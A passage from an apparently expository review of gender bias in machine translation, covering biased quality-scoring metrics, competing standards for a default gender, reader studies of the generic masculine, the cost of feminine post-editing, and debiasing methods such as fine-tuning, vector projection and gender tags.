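In *GAMBIT+*, Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues (2025) built a much larger test for the 2025 WMT competition in translation scoring. They started from the English texts of GAMBIT, the dataset used with GRAPE, and added Turkish and Finnish versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated each text into eleven gender-marking languages with the worker in one gender. In a separate session, it made a second version of each translation, changing only the worker's gender. The team removed any text whose two versions were identical in at least one language, which left 8,771 texts for each of 33 language pairs.

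A newer Claude model checked a tenth of the pairs for differences other than gender. It approved 98 percent of those in Portuguese but only 87 percent in Icelandic. The published Icelandic example distinguishes the two professors by adding the equivalents of "Mr" and "Mrs", and a scoring model might give a lower score to an added title for reasons unrelated to gender.

All ten scoring models gave significantly different scores to the two versions. For COMETKiwi 22, the average difference was 0.010, on scores that ran from about 0.62 to 0.87. Filandrianos and colleagues express each difference as a percentage of the model's range of scores, which gives 4 percent for COMETKiwi 22, 12 percent for MetricX-25-QE and 104 percent for UvA-MT. An average difference can't be larger than the range of individual scores, so the ranges probably come from averages. The percentages are too high to take literally,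 but they are still useful for comparing occupations.

The preference depended on the job. The ten jobs with the strongest masculine preference included ships' engineers, plumbers and people who set off explosives, with average differences of 15 to 18 percent. The ten at the other end included fashion models, childcare workers and midwives, but the feminine advantage in that group was never more than 7 percent. The scoring models therefore combine a masculine default with stereotyping, as the translation systems do.

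The mix of stereotyping and masculine default varies between models. MetricX-25-QE preferred the feminine form for all ten jobs at the feminine end, by 10 to 28 percent. Polycand-2 slightly preferred the masculine form for nine of the same ten. Stereotyping was evidently strong in MetricX-25-QE, while Polycand-2 mostly had a masculine default.

The scores also differed more when a text contained more gendered words. This suggests that each feminine article, noun or adjective lowers the score a little, and that the effects add up.

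Average differences were larger for translations from English than for those from Finnish or Turkish, for example 25 percent against 17 and 18 percent in Arabic. Filandrianos and colleagues suggest that associations between jobs and gender may be stronger in English, but there is probably a simpler explanation. UvA-MT, which had by far the largest differences, scored only translations from English. If the averages include it, as they appear to, that alone could produce the gap.

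### FairQE

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *FairQE*, tried to correct the scores without retraining the scoring model. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model looks for words in the English that reveal a person's gender or leave it open.
2. It rewrites the translation in the other possible genders, including a neutral version.
3. An ordinary scoring model scores every version, while a language model reasons about the differences and gives a score of its own.
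4. The method mixes the two scores, relying more on the language model when the ordinary scores differ more between genders.

For an ambiguous noun, let *b* be the difference between the highest and lowest ordinary scores. The language model's score gets a weight of *w* = 5*b* / (1 + 5*b*). Suppose the masculine version scores 0.84 and the feminine 0.80, with the neutral version in between. Then *b* is 0.04 and *w* is one sixth. If the language model gives both versions 0.90, the final scores are 0.850 and 0.817, so the difference shrinks by a sixth, from 0.040 to 0.033.

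The next table shows the feminine score as a percentage of the masculine score for ambiguous sentences. COMETKiwi 23 XL is a larger model from the same family, and the last column shows the smaller model with FairQE added.

| Target language | COMETKiwi 23 XL | COMETKiwi 22 | COMETKiwi 22 with FairQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 94.0% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| French | 90.3% | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| Italian | 92.6% | 97.9% | 99.2% |
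| Arabic | 98.4% | 98.5% | 99.4% |
| German | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Hindi | 98.4% | 99.1% | 99.7% |

FairQE reduced the average gap from 1.5 to 0.6 percent. The set of sentences for the first three languages differs from the set for the last three, so the table doesn't show that the bias is stronger in French than in German.

When the English revealed the gender, FairQE also raised the share of correct preferences, from 55 to 74 percent in Hindi and from 95 to 97 percent in Arabic. Even with FairQE, the preference for gendered over neutral translations remained in all three languages tested.

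Used alone, the language model's score left an average gap of 1.7 percent, slightly larger than that of uncorrected COMETKiwi 22. The improvement came from combining the two scores and comparing versions in different genders. In a general English-German test, FairQE's scores agreed with human judgments better than COMETKiwi 22's did, so the correction didn't reduce overall accuracy.

### From a biased score to a biased translator

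These studies show a bias in scoring, but none of them trained a translation model on data selected using a biased score and then counted the genders in the model's translations.

Zaranis and colleagues came closest to showing where the preference comes from, with a filtering test. At a typical cutoff of 0.8, CometKiwi 23 XXL kept 75 percent of the masculine Italian translations but only 63 percent of the matching feminine ones. Small differences in score can produce such a gap when many translations score near the cutoff.

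The filter would probably have only a modest effect on a training corpus. If 80 percent of the gendered forms were initially masculine and the filter kept the same shares, the masculine share would rise to about 83 percent (0.60 / 0.726). That increase is small compared with the existing imbalance, although repeated filtering could add to it.

In the ranking test by Zaranis and colleagues, choosing outputs by quality score changed the masculine skew only slightly. The test gives causal evidence about a system's output, but it did not change the translation model itself.

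Tuning could have a larger effect, depending on the method. Some methods train a model to prefer the higher-scoring of two translations, regardless of how much higher it scored. If the masculine version scores 0.84 and the feminine 0.83, the model is trained to prefer the masculine in every such comparison. A method that accounts for the size of the difference would push the model toward the masculine much less.

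The Tower models allow a rough check on the effect of filtering, since Zaranis and colleagues list Tower among the projects that filtered training data with quality scores. In Manna and colleagues' Italian tests, TowerBase's masculine default was almost exactly as strong as that of Llama 2, the model it was built on. The comparison isn't controlled, because the additional training changed much more than filtering alone would have, but it shows no sign of a large effect.

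## Whether a default gender is an error, and what it costs

A masculine translation of "The engineer finished the report" is not a mistake in itself, because the English allows either gender. Whether a thousand such translations together count as an error depends on what the system should have produced instead. There are at least four standards for this, and they conflict even in simple cases.

### Four standards for "engineer" and "nurse"

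Suppose that 80 percent of engineers are men and 90 percent of nurses are women. The table shows what each standard requires when a system translates 100 sentences without gender cues about each job.

| Standard | 100 engineers | 100 nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 masculine, 50 feminine | 50 masculine, 50 feminine |
| Workforce shares | 80 masculine, 20 feminine | 10 masculine, 90 feminine |
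| Masculine generic | 100 masculine | 100 masculine |
| No unsupported gender | 100 without a gender | 100 without a gender |

Following Deery and Bailey (2022), Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues say that comparing the output with equal gender shares tests its "normative correctness", or how well it matches an ideal, while comparing it with each gender's share of the workforce tests its "predictive accuracy".

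The equal-shares standard treats neither gender as the norm, but it only makes sense when applied to each job separately. A system that made every engineer masculine and every nurse feminine would still split these 200 sentences 50/50. When applied to each job, the standard requires masculine forms for half of the nurses, although only a tenth of nurses are men.

Using workforce shares requires choosing a workforce. Figures from France may not suit readers in Canada, where French is also an official language, and the English text may be about an engineer in Texas. The figures also change over time, so a system that once matched them would gradually become outdated. The people in a text may not resemble the workforce either. For example, articles about women in engineering mention a far higher share of female engineers than the profession has.

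The masculine generic relies on a convention that readers understand, not on statistics. The strictest standard forbids any gender that the source text doesn't support. A system that split its translations evenly between masculine and feminine would still violate this standard every time, because each translation would state a gender that the English left out. A single translation can meet the standard only where the target language has a suitable neutral wording.

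Existing systems don't meet any of the four. Their results in the GRAPE tests were too one-sided for equal shares, and they translated "nurse" as feminine, which doesn't fit a consistent masculine generic. Picking each job's majority gender would explain both results, but it wouldn't explain why most of the systems used masculine forms for "secretary" in French, since the job is held mostly by women.

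### Right about most people, wrong about the group

Picking the majority gender has a real argument behind it. Let *p* be the share of men in a job and *q* the share of translations that a system makes masculine, choosing without any information about the person. Its chance of being right is:

accuracy = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

For a job that is 70 percent male, this comes to 0.3 + 0.4*q*. Accuracy therefore rises with *q* and is highest when every translation is masculine. The table shows the expected results for 100 people in that job, 70 men and 30 women.

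| Translations made masculine | People given the right gender | Women made masculine | Men made feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| 70% | 58 | 21 | 21 |
| 50% | 50 | 15 | 35 |

A system that always writes the masculine gets the gender of 70 people right, which is the most that guessing can achieve. But its 100 translations include no women, although three in ten workers in the job are women. If the system matches the workforce instead, the proportions are right, but 12 more people get the wrong gender. With a single gendered output, no setting of *q* achieves both aims unless the job is evenly split or everyone in it has the same gender. Farkas and Németh's formula rewards accuracy about individuals, while GRAPE with workforce figures rewards accuracy about the group.

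Defaulting to the masculine becomes a much worse trade as a job approaches an even gender split. For a job that is 51 percent male, it is one percentage point more accurate than tossing a coin, and it leaves the other 49 percent of workers out of the text.

Average accuracy also hides that the errors all fall on women. With the majority rule, the system gives the wrong gender in every ambiguous sentence about a woman in this job and in none about a man. The argument from accuracy would be stronger if the system marked the gender as a guess, but a single output presents a 70 percent guess as if it were certain.

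### The case for the masculine default

The best defence of *el ingeniero* is that it doesn't imply the engineer is a man. In a report on the language of the Spanish constitution, the Real Academia Española (2020) argues that the masculine is the unmarked form, the one speakers use when nothing calls for the feminine. Spanish speakers understand *los pasajeros del avión* ("the plane's passengers") to include women.

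The Academy's strongest evidence is grammatical agreement. Spanish uses the masculine plural *juntos* ("together") to describe a man and a woman who live together. It also uses the masculine plural when nouns of different genders refer to things. The constitution requires a trade union's structure (*estructura*, feminine) and functioning (*funcionamiento*, masculine) to be *democráticos*. Neither noun refers to anyone with a gender, so the masculine here is purely grammatical.

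The convention of using the masculine for people of unspecified gender also has practical merits for translation. Human translators follow it, and if a system did so every time, readers could learn not to infer a person's gender from the masculine form.

But the Academy's examples are mostly plurals, and the report says the masculine is unmarked "especially" in the plural, whereas "The engineer finished the report" is about one particular person. The Academy also concedes that *los enfermeros* ("the nurses") rarely includes female nurses, because nursing has traditionally been women's work. It advises mentioning women explicitly in such cases, which doesn't justify *la enfermera* for a nurse who may be a man. A system that writes *el ingeniero* and *la enfermera* gives readers little reason to treat its masculine forms as generic, since its choice of gender evidently depends on the job.

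### How readers interpret masculine nouns

Whether a masculine noun works as a generic depends on how readers interpret it, which psychologists have tested for decades. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Generically intended, but specifically interpreted* (2008), Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues gave people pairs of sentences in French, German or English. In one pair, described in *Effects of gender sensitive language in job listings*, the first sentence was "The social workers were walking through the station", and the second mentioned that several of the women, or several of the men, weren't wearing a coat. Participants had to decide whether the second sentence was a sensible continuation of the first.

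The experiment used 36 nouns for groups of people: 12 stereotypically male, 12 stereotypically female and 12 neutral. The French and German nouns were all in the masculine plural. English speakers' answers followed the stereotypes. French and German speakers accepted continuations about men more often for all three types of noun, even after words for nurses and beauticians. The Psychologist reported that they also took longer to accept continuations about women.

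*Some grammatical rules are more difficult than others*, a later review by Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues (2009), argues that people learn the generic rule at school but don't readily apply it while reading. It also describes a repeat of the experiment in Norwegian, which has largely dropped its feminine job titles and uses the old masculine for everyone. Norwegian students followed stereotypes for nouns that had them, but still favored men for neutral nouns. A masculine form can apparently keep some of its male meaning for a generation after the feminine form falls out of use.

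Other results are more favorable to the generic masculine. Worldcrunch's *A cold German takedown of gender inclusive language* cites a 2012 study in which German speakers understood 97 percent of masculine plurals as neutral. *Welche Geschlechtsvorstellungen erzeugen nicht-referenzielle (generische) Maskulina?* (Bröder and Rosar, 2025) describes what appears to be the same study, by De Backer and De Cuypere. But in that description, participants read job titles as specifically male 92.2 percent of the time, particularly in the singular, compared with 74.2 percent for other roles, such as "visitor".

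Differences in method may explain part of the conflict over plurals. De Backer and De Cuypere asked a multiple-choice question with "male and/or female" among the answers, which gave people a chance to remember the rule. The 2008 experiment recorded how people responded to the next sentence, without any mention of the rule.

Bröder and Rosar also criticise most earlier experiments for testing sentences about particular people, where a male reading is to be expected. They think a masculine noun is more likely to include women in a statement about a whole class, such as "A hairdresser usually doesn't work on Mondays". They had about 60 people read sentences of this kind and fill gaps in the next sentence with first names. Participants were more likely to give women's names after plurals and after stereotypically female nouns. They mostly gave men's names after singular nouns with a male stereotype,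 such as *Programmierer* ("programmer").

This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but it does little to justify a translation system's use of *der Arzt* in "The doctor finished the shift", because the noun there is singular and refers to a particular doctor.

The largest test is a German replication by twelve laboratories. Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries*, asked 2,697 people to name three famous politicians, singers, athletes and so on, and varied the wording. People named 41 percent more women when the request used both forms, as in *Politikerinnen und Politiker*, than when it used the masculine plural. When it used *PolitikerInnen*, a written form with a capital I in the middle, they named about twice as many as with the masculine plural.

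The experiment also included a neutral wording, similar to "three persons in the domain of politics". Brohmer and colleagues found that participants recalled only 19 percent more women with this wording than with the masculine, and in their pilot studies the numbers were about the same. So the masculine itself seems to suppress thoughts of women only a little, while mentioning women explicitly has a much larger effect. For translation, this suggests that replacing *los médicos* with a neutral phrase may change readers' impressions less than the debate implies, though recalling celebrities is quite different from picturing an unknown doctor.

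Spanish results are mixed. In *Is There a Woman in Los Candidatos?* (2025), 837 people read a job applicant's profile and then chose a photograph of the applicant. Men who had read masculine forms chose a woman about 30 percent of the time, according to the study's statistical model. Women who had read the same forms chose a man 58 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from an even split. The study reports that men chose more male photographs after masculine forms than after any alternative, but its comparison with neutral nouns fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

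The same study reviews earlier work on Spanish. In 1995, Nissen found a strong male bias among Spanish students, which had faded by 2005. However, participants filled in the questionnaires at home and had time to reflect. Anaya Ramírez and colleagues tested 36 Mexican students and found a male bias for stereotypically male nouns, such as "firefighters", but none for neutral or stereotypically female ones.

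Overall, the evidence suggests that readers take masculine nouns to refer to men, most clearly when the noun is a singular job title or refers to a particular person. The masculine default in translation systems is also most visible in these cases. Although the masculine is conventionally used as a generic form, a reader of *el ingeniero* will probably picture a man.

### What it takes to make a translation feminine

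Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024), in *What the Harm?*, measured a more tangible effect, the work of correcting a translation. Their typical case is a woman who translates her biography and has to change the masculine forms. They recruited 74 professional translators working into Italian, Spanish or German, and 14 Italian high-school students, to revise Google Translate's output from English.

For each set of 250 sentences, the team collected one feminine and one masculine version. Each participant revised about 30 sentences, half into each gender, and never saw the same sentence twice. The team told participants to keep changes to a minimum, though they could fix other serious errors. Participants knew which gender each person should have, but not the purpose of the study.

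The table gives times in hours and minutes for all 250 sentences, with the feminine version first. The edit figures are HTER scores, roughly the number of edits per 100 words.

| Sentences | Participants | Time, feminine / masculine | Edits per 100 words | Sentences changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, with a gender cue | Italian professionals | 2:58 / 2:11 | 8.2 / 5.2 | 142 / 83 |
| TED talks, ambiguous "I" | Italian professionals | 2:33 / 1:27 | 8.1 / 3.2 | 226 / 58 |
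| Wikipedia, ambiguous | Italian professionals | 2:38 / 0:57 | 16.5 / 5.5 | 243 / 70 |
| Wikipedia, ambiguous | Spanish professionals | 2:13 / 1:13 | 14.9 / 5.8 | 242 / 93 |
| Wikipedia, ambiguous | German professionals | 2:12 / 0:30 | 15.6 / 2.5 | 228 / 40 |
| Wikipedia, ambiguous | Italian students | 2:08 / 0:29 | 13.2 / 1.8 | 242 / 38 |
| Average | | 2:27 / 1:08 | 12.7 / 4.0 | 221 / 64 |

On average, the feminine versions took 2.2 times as long and needed 3.2 times as many edits. (The paper's introduction gives four times as many edits, but its figure of 220 percent more means 3.2 times.) All the differences in time and edits were statistically significant. The average gap of 79 minutes is about 19 seconds per sentence, so a biography with ten such sentences would take a woman about three minutes longer to correct.

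The gap was smallest where the English had a gender cue, because the system could then often get a woman's gender right without help. Even there, the feminine versions took 36 percent longer.

Savoldi and colleagues report that students needed 330 percent more time for the feminine versions than for the masculine ones, compared with 178 percent more for professionals on the same sentences. In minutes, however, the two gaps were almost the same, at 98 and 101. The percentage was larger for students because they corrected little except gender, so their masculine versions took hardly any time.

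The timing method probably exaggerates the difference, because a sentence that a participant left unchanged counted as taking no time, even though the participant had to read it. On average, participants left 186 masculine sentences unchanged but only 29 feminine ones. If reading each of these took ten seconds, the true gap would be about 53 minutes instead of 79. The edit counts don't have this problem, and they show a larger relative difference than the times do.

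Savoldi and colleagues also checked whether a standard automatic measure of gender bias predicted the extra work. The measure is the difference between the output's BLEU scores against a feminine and a masculine reference translation. It correlated only weakly with the difference in edits (−0.19) and in time (−0.18), so a developer who improves such a score can't assume that women will have less to correct.

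### Converting the work into money

The study then estimated what a customer would pay a translator to do these corrections, using the three Italian sets that professionals revised. The average set had 5,629 English words, and the assumed price for a full translation was €0.09 per word. Translators often charge a fraction of that price for correcting machine output, and the study considers two ways of setting the fraction:

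- **By the amount of editing.** The customer pays 35 percent of the full price if the HTER score is below 10, and 40 percent if it is between 10 and 20. The feminine versions averaged 10.92 and the masculine ones 4.60, so the feminine text costs €202.63 and the masculine one €177.30.
- **By the length of the English text.** Both versions cost €177.30, at 35 percent of the full price. The translator does the extra work for nothing.

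With the first method, the customer pays €25.33 (14 percent) more for a feminine text. That figure depends heavily on where the price bands begin, because the score of 10.92 is only just above the limit. If the customer paid for each set separately, only the ambiguous Wikipedia sentences would cost more in the feminine, because the other two sets scored about 8.

The extra work for the translator in the second method depends less on such details. Across the three sets, recorded editing time averaged 163 minutes for the feminine versions and 92 minutes for the masculine ones, for the same fee.

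These figures come from sentences chosen because their translation has to show someone's gender. Such sentences are common in biographies and CVs but almost absent from washing-machine manuals. The study also tested only one system, and left out language models because most users and translation companies then relied on standard translation services. Someone who uses a language model can state the person's gender in the request, which might avoid much of the editing, but they have to know about the problem and read the target language well enough to check the result.

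### Harms that nobody has measured

Researchers often claim much larger harms. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues write that biased translations shape people's ideas of gender roles, and through them hiring, career ambitions and pay. They cite the European Commission's gender equality strategy, but in their own experiments they count translations and don't test any effect on people. Vanmassenhove defines gender bias as a skew in language that creates "representational (and in some cases allocational) harms". Representational harm concerns how a group appears, and allocational harm concerns what its members receive, such as jobs or services. By that definition, a count of masculine forms demonstrates the skew but not the harm that bias also requires.

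Evidence is lacking partly because few researchers have studied users. Savoldi and colleagues reviewed 105 papers on gender in machine translation and found only 24 that relied on people to assess bias. In 18 of those, the people judged translation quality and were not studied as users who might be affected.

The best evidence for wider effects comes from human-written text. Gygax and colleagues' 2009 review describes an experiment by Chatard and colleagues with French-speaking pupils aged fourteen and fifteen. The pupils felt more capable of training for a job when its description used both masculine and feminine forms than when it used only the masculine. Both boys and girls felt this way, so the wording can't have worked only by making girls feel included.

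Brohmer and colleagues summarise three further experiments. Women at American universities felt less drawn to a job when the advertisement used only "he". Primary-school girls reported less interest in typically male jobs when the titles were masculine. In a hiring exercise, participants rated men as more suitable than women for high-status positions when the job title was masculine, but not when it included both forms. Brohmer and colleagues also cite contrary work on the hiring result by Castilla and Rho (2023), and warn that several studies in this field had too few participants to be reliable.

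These experiments make it plausible that a job advertisement with a machine-translated masculine title discourages some women from applying. They don't show how often this happens, or how large the effect is when an applicant sees dozens of advertisements, most of them already in the masculine. An employer could test this by publishing machine-translated advertisements in two versions, one with masculine titles and one with both masculine and feminine titles, and comparing who applies.

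## Changing the model's preference

Developers can change a model's gender choices by training it further, editing its internal representations or adding information to its input. These methods can make the model rely more on pronouns such as "she", weaken its default gender choice, or do both. Any of these effects can raise accuracy on sentences with "she", so developers can tell whether the default has changed only by testing sentences without a gender cue.

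Further training can evidently improve a model's use of cues while moving its masculine default in either direction. TowerPlus follows pronouns far better than Gemma2, the model it was built on, but has a stronger masculine default. Manna and colleagues found a weaker default in GemmaX2, another translation model built on Gemma2. In Spanish, its minimal pair accuracy rose from 20.4 to 72.2 percent, while its masculine share for sentences with "they" fell from 87.4 to 73.4 percent. TowerInstruct's default also became less masculine, though its accuracy about men fell.

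Rescigno and colleagues define a person as ambiguous when the context contains no cue to their gender. Even a model that used context perfectly would therefore need some other way to choose a gender in the translation, yet the researchers attribute the masculine default for ambiguous people partly to poor use of context.

### Fine-tuning on 388 sentences

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a small set of new examples. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, Saunders and Byrne (2020) fine-tuned systems that translate English into German, Spanish and Hebrew. For each of 194 job titles, they wrote two training sentences, such as "The doctor finished his work" and "The doctor finished her work". They drafted the translations with a machine translation system and checked them by hand. Fine-tuning took minutes on one graphics processor.

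A model trained only on short, nearly identical sentences soon gets worse at translating everything else, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Saunders and Byrne tried three ways to limit it. The simplest was to stop training once BLEU on a separate set of ordinary sentences had fallen by 5 percent.

Another was elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty for changing parameters that matter to general translation:

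L′(θ) = L(θ) + λ Σ *F*<sub>j</sub> (θ<sub>j</sub> − θ<sub>j</sub><sup>old</sup>)²

L is the ordinary penalty on the new sentences, and θ<sub>j</sub><sup>old</sup> is the value of parameter *j* before fine-tuning. *F*<sub>j</sub> estimates how much that parameter matters for the original training data, and λ sets the strength of the whole term. Moving a parameter by 0.1 adds λ to the penalty if *F*<sub>j</sub> is 100, but only 0.01λ if *F*<sub>j</sub> is 1. Fine-tuning therefore mostly changes the parameters that ordinary translation depends on least.

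The last method was to keep both models. The original model translates the sentence, a program lists versions that differ only in gender, and the fine-tuned model picks one. The fine-tuned model can do little damage to the rest of the wording because it doesn't write the translation.

The table gives accuracy on WinoMT, BLEU on ordinary text, and the masculine share implied by the published ratios of masculine to feminine translations. WinoMT has equal numbers of men and women, so the correct share is about 50 percent.

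| System | German accuracy | BLEU | Masculine share | Spanish accuracy | BLEU | Masculine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.1% | 42.7 | 77% | 49.6% | 27.8 | 86% |
| Fine-tuned, stopped early | 78.3% | 40.8 | 57% | 68.6% | 26.7 | 66% |
| Fine-tuned fully | 85.3% | 36.5 | 47% | 72.4% | 25.3 | 60% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 74.2% | 42.2 | 62% | 67.8% | 27.2 | 67% |
| Original wording, gender chosen by the fully tuned model | 81.7% | 42.5 | 52% | 68.4% | 27.7 | 64% |

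Keeping both models gave most of the gain in accuracy with almost no loss in BLEU. This approach also works on commercial systems, because it needs only their translations. It raised the accuracy of Google Translate's 2019 Spanish output from 53.1 to 68.9 percent.

The gains don't come only from learning feminine job titles that appear in the test. Saunders and Byrne repeated the experiment without any job that occurs in WinoMT, substituting sentences such as "The tall woman finished her work". Accuracy still reached 71.2 percent in German and 64.1 percent in Spanish.

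In Hebrew, full fine-tuning raised accuracy from 51.3 to 72.6 percent and produced equal numbers of masculine and feminine forms. But the system was still 21 points more accurate on stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones, down from 26, so a system can produce both forms equally often and still stereotype considerably.

Developers can also use real sentences instead of constructed ones. The 2021 survey *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* describes how Costa-jussà and de Jorge fine-tuned on natural gender-balanced text and added general text to limit forgetting.

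### When a pronoun affects the wrong person

Each of the 388 sentences contains "his" or "her", so they train the model to follow a gender cue. Saunders and Byrne set aside sentences without one, such as "The doctor had been busy", and didn't report how fine-tuning changed their translation.

A follow-up paper, *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It* (Saunders, Sallis and Byrne, 2020), offers indirect evidence. It examines the other person in each WinoMT sentence, whose gender the English leaves open.

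After fine-tuning on a version of the 388 sentences, the model matched the second person's gender to the pronoun 27 percentage points more often in German and 30 points more often in Spanish. Those sentences each mentioned only one person, and the model apparently applied the pronoun's gender to everyone. It even matched the second person to the pronoun more often than it matched the person the pronoun referred to.

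This side effect could mislead anyone who counts the genders in a model's translations. Half of the gendered pronouns in WinoMT are feminine, so a model that copied the pronoun's gender to both people would translate about half of the ambiguous people as women. Its default would look balanced, but the model might still write the masculine *el médico* whenever there was no pronoun to copy.

### Gender-swapped training examples

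Another way to balance the data is to add a copy of each gendered sentence with the genders reversed. This is easy in English, where a program can replace "he" with "she" and "man" with "woman". In Spanish or German, the program would also have to find every article, noun and adjective that refers to the same person.

Saunders and Byrne avoided that difficulty by swapping only the English words and having the original model translate the result. They used the 11 to 12 percent of their training sentences that contained a gendered English word, which came to over two million sentences for German. The table compares accuracy on WinoMT after fine-tuning on these sentences with and without the swapped copies.

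| System | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.1% | 49.6% | 51.3% |
| Fine-tuned on unswapped sentences | 60.7% | 53.0% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned on unswapped and swapped sentences | 64.0% | 52.8% | 48.3% |

Swapping helped in German, made no real difference in Spanish and hurt in Hebrew. Including the swapped copies changed BLEU by no more than 0.2 points. The likely weakness is the translation step. If the original model translates a female doctor as *el médico*, the new training example pairs "she" with a masculine noun and reinforces the mistake it should correct. Careful human translations of the swapped sentences might work much better.

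Even perfect swapping would leave out the sentences that matter most for ambiguous nouns. "The doctor finished the shift" has no gendered word to swap, so its masculine translation stays in the training data without a feminine counterpart. To change the default directly, a developer could add a second translation of each such sentence in the other gender. If every sentence had one masculine and one feminine translation, the training penalty would be lowest when the model gave both genders a probability of 50 percent. Saunders and Byrne didn't try this.

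### Removing a gender direction

A model stores each token as a list of numbers called a vector. Vectors for "he" and "she", or "man" and "woman", tend to differ in a similar way, and researchers can express this difference as a direction *g* of length one. To remove it from a job title's vector *v*, they subtract the part of *v* that lies along *g*:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *g*) *g*

Suppose vectors have only two numbers and *g* is (1, 0). If "mechanic" is (0.5, 0.7) and "nurse" is (−0.6, 0.8), they become (0, 0.7) and (0, 0.8). The two vectors still differ in the second number, but no longer in the first, which carried the gender association.

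*Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* (2024) tested three such methods on OPUS-MT. Hard-Debiasing finds the gender direction from a list of gendered word pairs. INLP trains a simple classifier to detect gender and removes the direction the classifier relies on. LEACE makes the smallest change that stops every linear classifier from detecting gender.

The test used the 1,584 anti-stereotypical sentences in WinoMT. With the best method for each language, accuracy rose from 57.7 to 61.9 percent in German, from 45.6 to 48.4 in Hebrew and from 41.0 to 41.2 in Russian. These gains are far smaller than those from fine-tuning. The study also reports that LEACE averaged 53.8 percent across the three languages. That can't be right if the results above are the best, because they average only 50.5.

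Changing the vector of every token garbled the translations. Changing only the job titles that the tokenizer keeps whole worked best. These made up 83 percent of the titles in German, 65 percent in Hebrew and 59 percent in Russian. According to the study, the low share in Russian may explain the poor result there. But Hebrew's share was only slightly higher and its improvement was much larger, so the many Russian job titles with a single form for both genders may also have contributed.

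Hard-Debiasing and LEACE lowered BLEU slightly, while INLP lowered it more as gender accuracy improved.

Hard-Debiasing changed 184 of the 1,584 Hebrew translations. In a manual check, about 59 of these had gone from the wrong gender to the right one and about six from right to wrong, a net gain of roughly three percentage points. Some of the others changed the gender of a person whose gender the English doesn't specify. For example, the auditor in "The salesperson talked to the auditor because she was worried about the audit" went from masculine to feminine. Both forms are correct, so the change doesn't affect the accuracy score.

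The method can therefore change how ambiguous nouns are translated, but there is little reason to expect a balanced result. Making "mechanic" and "nurse" equally genderless removes one cause of the difference between their translations, but it doesn't determine which gender the decoder produces. If the decoder itself defaults to the masculine, both nouns could come out masculine. In the test by Staliūnaitė and colleagues, the debiased model still translated the ambiguous "mechanic" as masculine in Spanish, French and Russian, while in Ukrainian the translation changed from always masculine to always feminine.

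### Tags that state the gender

A gender tag is a marker added to the English text that specifies which gender the model should use. Developers train the model on tagged examples and then tag the sentences they want to translate. Saunders and Byrne note that tagging a speaker's gender allows control over the translation but doesn't by itself remove the bias.

In their 2020 follow-up, Saunders and colleagues put the tag directly after the person noun. To stop it from affecting other people in the sentence, they used training examples with two people of different genders, each with a tag. The table shows accuracy on WinoMT with and without tags during translation.

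| System and input | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no tags | 60.1% | 49.6% |
| Tag-trained model, no tags | 57.5% | 47.9% |
| Tag-trained model, tags from a program | 79.9% | 77.7% |
| Tag-trained model, correct tags | 77.4% | 80.6% |

With correct tags, the second person's gender matched the pronoun only about one point more often than before, so the training examples had largely stopped the pronoun's gender from spreading to that person. Without tags, the model was slightly worse than the original, so the whole improvement came from the information in the tags, which the program derived from the pronoun. "The doctor finished the shift" has no pronoun, so a correct tag has to come from the user or from elsewhere in the document.

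### Tags and corrections in Ukrainian

Tagging can fail even when the information is available, as Ivanovs, Welsh and Selenica (2026) show in *Mitigating Gender Bias in English-Ukrainian Machine Translation Models*. They fine-tuned OPUS-MT and mBART on 1,287 sentences about occupations. A script put a female, male or neutral tag at the start of each sentence, depending on whether it contained a word such as "mother", "he" or "Anne".

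They also tried Lapa, an open Ukrainian language model based on Google's Gemma 3, as a corrector. They gave it the original system's translation and told it to put the occupation noun into a stated gender without changing the sentence's structure.

The test had 810 sentences covering 81 jobs. A fifth were about Anne, a fifth were about Tom, and the rest had no gender cue, such as "The baker called me today" or "Jessie is a nice baker". The averages in this table come from the published results for each type of sentence.

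| System | Anne: feminine | Tom: masculine | No cue: masculine |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 25% | 91% | 88% |
| OPUS-MT with tags | 12% | 94% | 93% |
| OPUS-MT corrected by Lapa | 69% | 94% | 86% |
| mBART | 50% | 94% | 88% |
| mBART with tags | 4% | 98% | 95% |
| mBART corrected by Lapa | 77% | 97% | 87% |

Tagging made both systems worse at translating sentences about Anne, and they used masculine forms more often when a sentence had no gender cue. For "Anne is an experienced ...", the tagged mBART system produced no feminine translations.

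Ivanovs and colleagues suggest that the tags conflicted with patterns from the models' earlier training, and that 1,287 examples were too few to overcome them. Their training data points to another cause. The script tagged "What's her teacher's name?" as female because of "her", but the Ukrainian translation has a masculine word for "teacher". In such examples the tag isn't a reliable guide to the gender of the job title, so the model is less likely to learn to use it. The script's list of male words also includes "soldier" and "carpenter", so it would tag "The carpenter called me today" as male.

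Tagging also cut BLEU from 42.3 to 28.5 for OPUS-MT and from 48.7 to 22.2 for mBART. COMET, a learned quality score, stayed almost the same, which suggests that the wording changed more than the meaning.

Lapa's corrections worked much better for Anne, without harming accuracy for Tom, and raised BLEU for both systems. But the prompt stated the correct gender, so this tested rewriting, not working out the gender or choosing it fairly. The annotators also counted a sentence as feminine if it had any feminine marking, even when a feminine adjective stood beside a masculine job title. Where the English had no gender cue, the share of masculine translations fell by only one or two points.

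The study's main accuracy figure, 86.9 percent for mBART with Lapa, does not show this difference because it counts masculine translations as correct when there is no cue. By this measure, a system that translated every person noun as masculine would score 80 percent.

### Asking a language model to choose fairly

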